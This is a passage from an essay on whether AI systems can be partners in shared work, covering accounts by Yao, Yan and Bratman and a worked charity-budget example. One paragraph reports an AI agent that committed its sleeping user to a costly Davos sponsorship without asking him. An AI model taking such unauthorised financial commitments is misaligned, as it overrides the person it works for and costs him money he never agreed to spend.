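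Weak collaboration can easily be mistaken for partnership because it involves so much conversation. It may be especially hard on novices, since working out what went wrong often takes knowledge they lack. Someone who sees that a total is too high but doesn't know why can only report it and hope the system finds the cause. Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed professionals who worked on AI systems, so their study offers no direct evidence about novices. It also did not measure whether grounded collaboration gave better results.

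Practitioners described reducing the burden by breaking the work into smaller stages, asking the AI to restate what it had understood, and making it easy to go back to an earlier version. A novice can do all of these in an ordinary chat. Restated assumptions are probably the most useful, because the novice can check each one against what they know about their own situation.

Riedl and Weidmann also found no sign that particular people and particular questions combined in special ways, as they might if people and AI were adjusting to each other. One possible interpretation they offer is that people adapt to the AI but current models do not adapt to them.

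### Whether an AI can be a partner

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on legal liability, holds that current AI systems have no intentions of the form "we will do this together", make no commitments, and can't have common knowledge with anyone. If this means an AI can't be a partner, then it can't share work with an expert or a novice. But the systems adjust to feedback and break a goal into steps, which creates what Yao calls a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Users then trust the system as if it were a partner and check it less.

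One of Yao's cases has little to do with competence. A man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He needed no special training to see that the sponsorship was a bad idea, and he would presumably have refused if the agent had woken him to ask, as a human assistant probably would have.

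In *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate*, a paper about education, Yan (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in milder terms. Yan argues that an AI can be a functional collaborator, which takes turns, offers criticism and helps reach a goal. It can't be an authentic collaborator, in Yan's view, because it lacks consciousness and can't share a mental state with anyone. Yan thinks designers should aim for functional rather than authentic collaboration.

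Other researchers have been more willing to include computers. Grosz and Kraus (1996) developed a theory of collaborative planning for teams of people and computers, in which several agents have intentions towards a common goal. On such a theory, whether a system has an intention depends on the role a plan plays in its behavior, such as ruling out conflicting actions. Bratman also describes intentions largely by their role, and he allows that different psychological mechanisms might fill the same role, though he was discussing human minds. His conditions for acting together are only sufficient, so an AI that doesn't meet them might still act together with someone in another way.

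An AI is harder to hold accountable. Bratman (2008) discusses Gilbert's view that people who act together owe it to each other to do their parts, and are entitled to complain if someone doesn't. A user can complain to an AI, and it will probably apologise, but it has nothing to lose. Bratman's own account doesn't depend on such obligations, but it leaves out relationships in which one party has authority over the other, and a user can usually overrule an AI or end the conversation at any time.

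The two explanations for why sharing might fail give different answers for other pairs of workers.

| Who works together | If the competence gap is the obstacle | If the AI's lack of commitment is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Two accountants | Can share the work | Can share the work |
| An accountant and a client | Cannot share the parts the client can't assess | Can share the work |
| An accountant and an AI | Can share the work | Cannot share the work |
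| A novice and an AI | Cannot share the parts the novice can't assess | Cannot share the work |

The example of the architect's client is a good reason to doubt the middle column, at least when the client has grounds for trust. If the right-hand column is correct, teaching the novice accountancy would not make the AI a partner. It would still help the novice catch errors, which may matter more to them than whether the work is shared in the philosophical sense.

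### A charity's budget

Suppose the treasurer of a small charity wants to know whether it can afford a part-time coordinator for $5,000 a year. The treasurer is a retired nurse who knows the charity well but has never built a financial model, and asks an AI to make one in a spreadsheet.

The charity expects $36,000 in donations and a $24,000 grant. It expects to spend $15,000 on its minibus and $39,000 on everything else. The AI calculates a surplus of $6,000 and reports that the charity can afford the coordinator.

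The treasurer objects that the grant is only for the minibus. The AI separates the grant from the general budget, which shows that the charity has no surplus it can spend freely. The grant has $9,000 left, which can only be spent on the minibus, and the general budget is $3,000 short. The AI asks whether any other costs could count as minibus costs. The treasurer remembers that the $4,000 insurance bill could, and knows that the funder would accept it. Moving that bill to the grant gives the general budget a $1,000 surplus, which is still $4,000 less than the charity needs for the coordinator.

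Neither the treasurer nor the AI would have reached this result alone. The treasurer supplied a fact about the grant, and the AI worked out what followed from it and asked a useful question, which the treasurer could answer. Each one's contribution gave the other a reason to change something. This part of the work was shared, at least in Yan's functional sense, although Yao would say it only looked shared.

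The treasurer delegated the formulas that spread income and spending over the year. They can't read the formulas, but they know what the results should be for last year. They enter last year's figures, and the model gives the same closing balance as the bank statement. This doesn't prove that every formula is right, but it gives the treasurer a reason to rely on them.

The AI also adds a line saying there is only a 1 in 600 chance of losing half the donations. The treasurer finds this reassuring and leaves it in. The charity has ten regular donors who give $3,600 each, and the AI has assumed that each has a 10% chance of stopping, whatever the others do. On that assumption, the chance that five or more stop is about 0.16%. But five of the donors work at the same factory. If there is a 10% chance that the factory closes and all five stop giving, the chance of losing half the donations is about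 10%, roughly 60 times as high.

| Part of the budget | What the treasurer could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the budget is for | Set the aim | The treasurer's own |
| Separating the grant from other money | Object, explain and answer questions | Shared |
| Monthly formulas | Test them against last year's accounts | Delegated |
| Chance of losing donations | Accept the figure or delete it | Merely approved |

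By Cao's test of authorship, the treasurer controlled the standards for the first two parts and had none for the last. Yet the treasurer knew about the factory. They didn't mention it because they had no idea it affected the calculation, and the AI didn't ask. Human teams make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues cite classic experiments in which groups focused on what everyone knew and neglected information that only one member had.

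The treasurer could have improved this part of the budget without studying probability. If the AI had asked whether any single event could make several donors stop giving at the same time, the treasurer could have told it about the factory and so supplied the most important fact in the calculation. They would still have had to trust the AI to redo the calculation, or ask someone at the bank to look at it.
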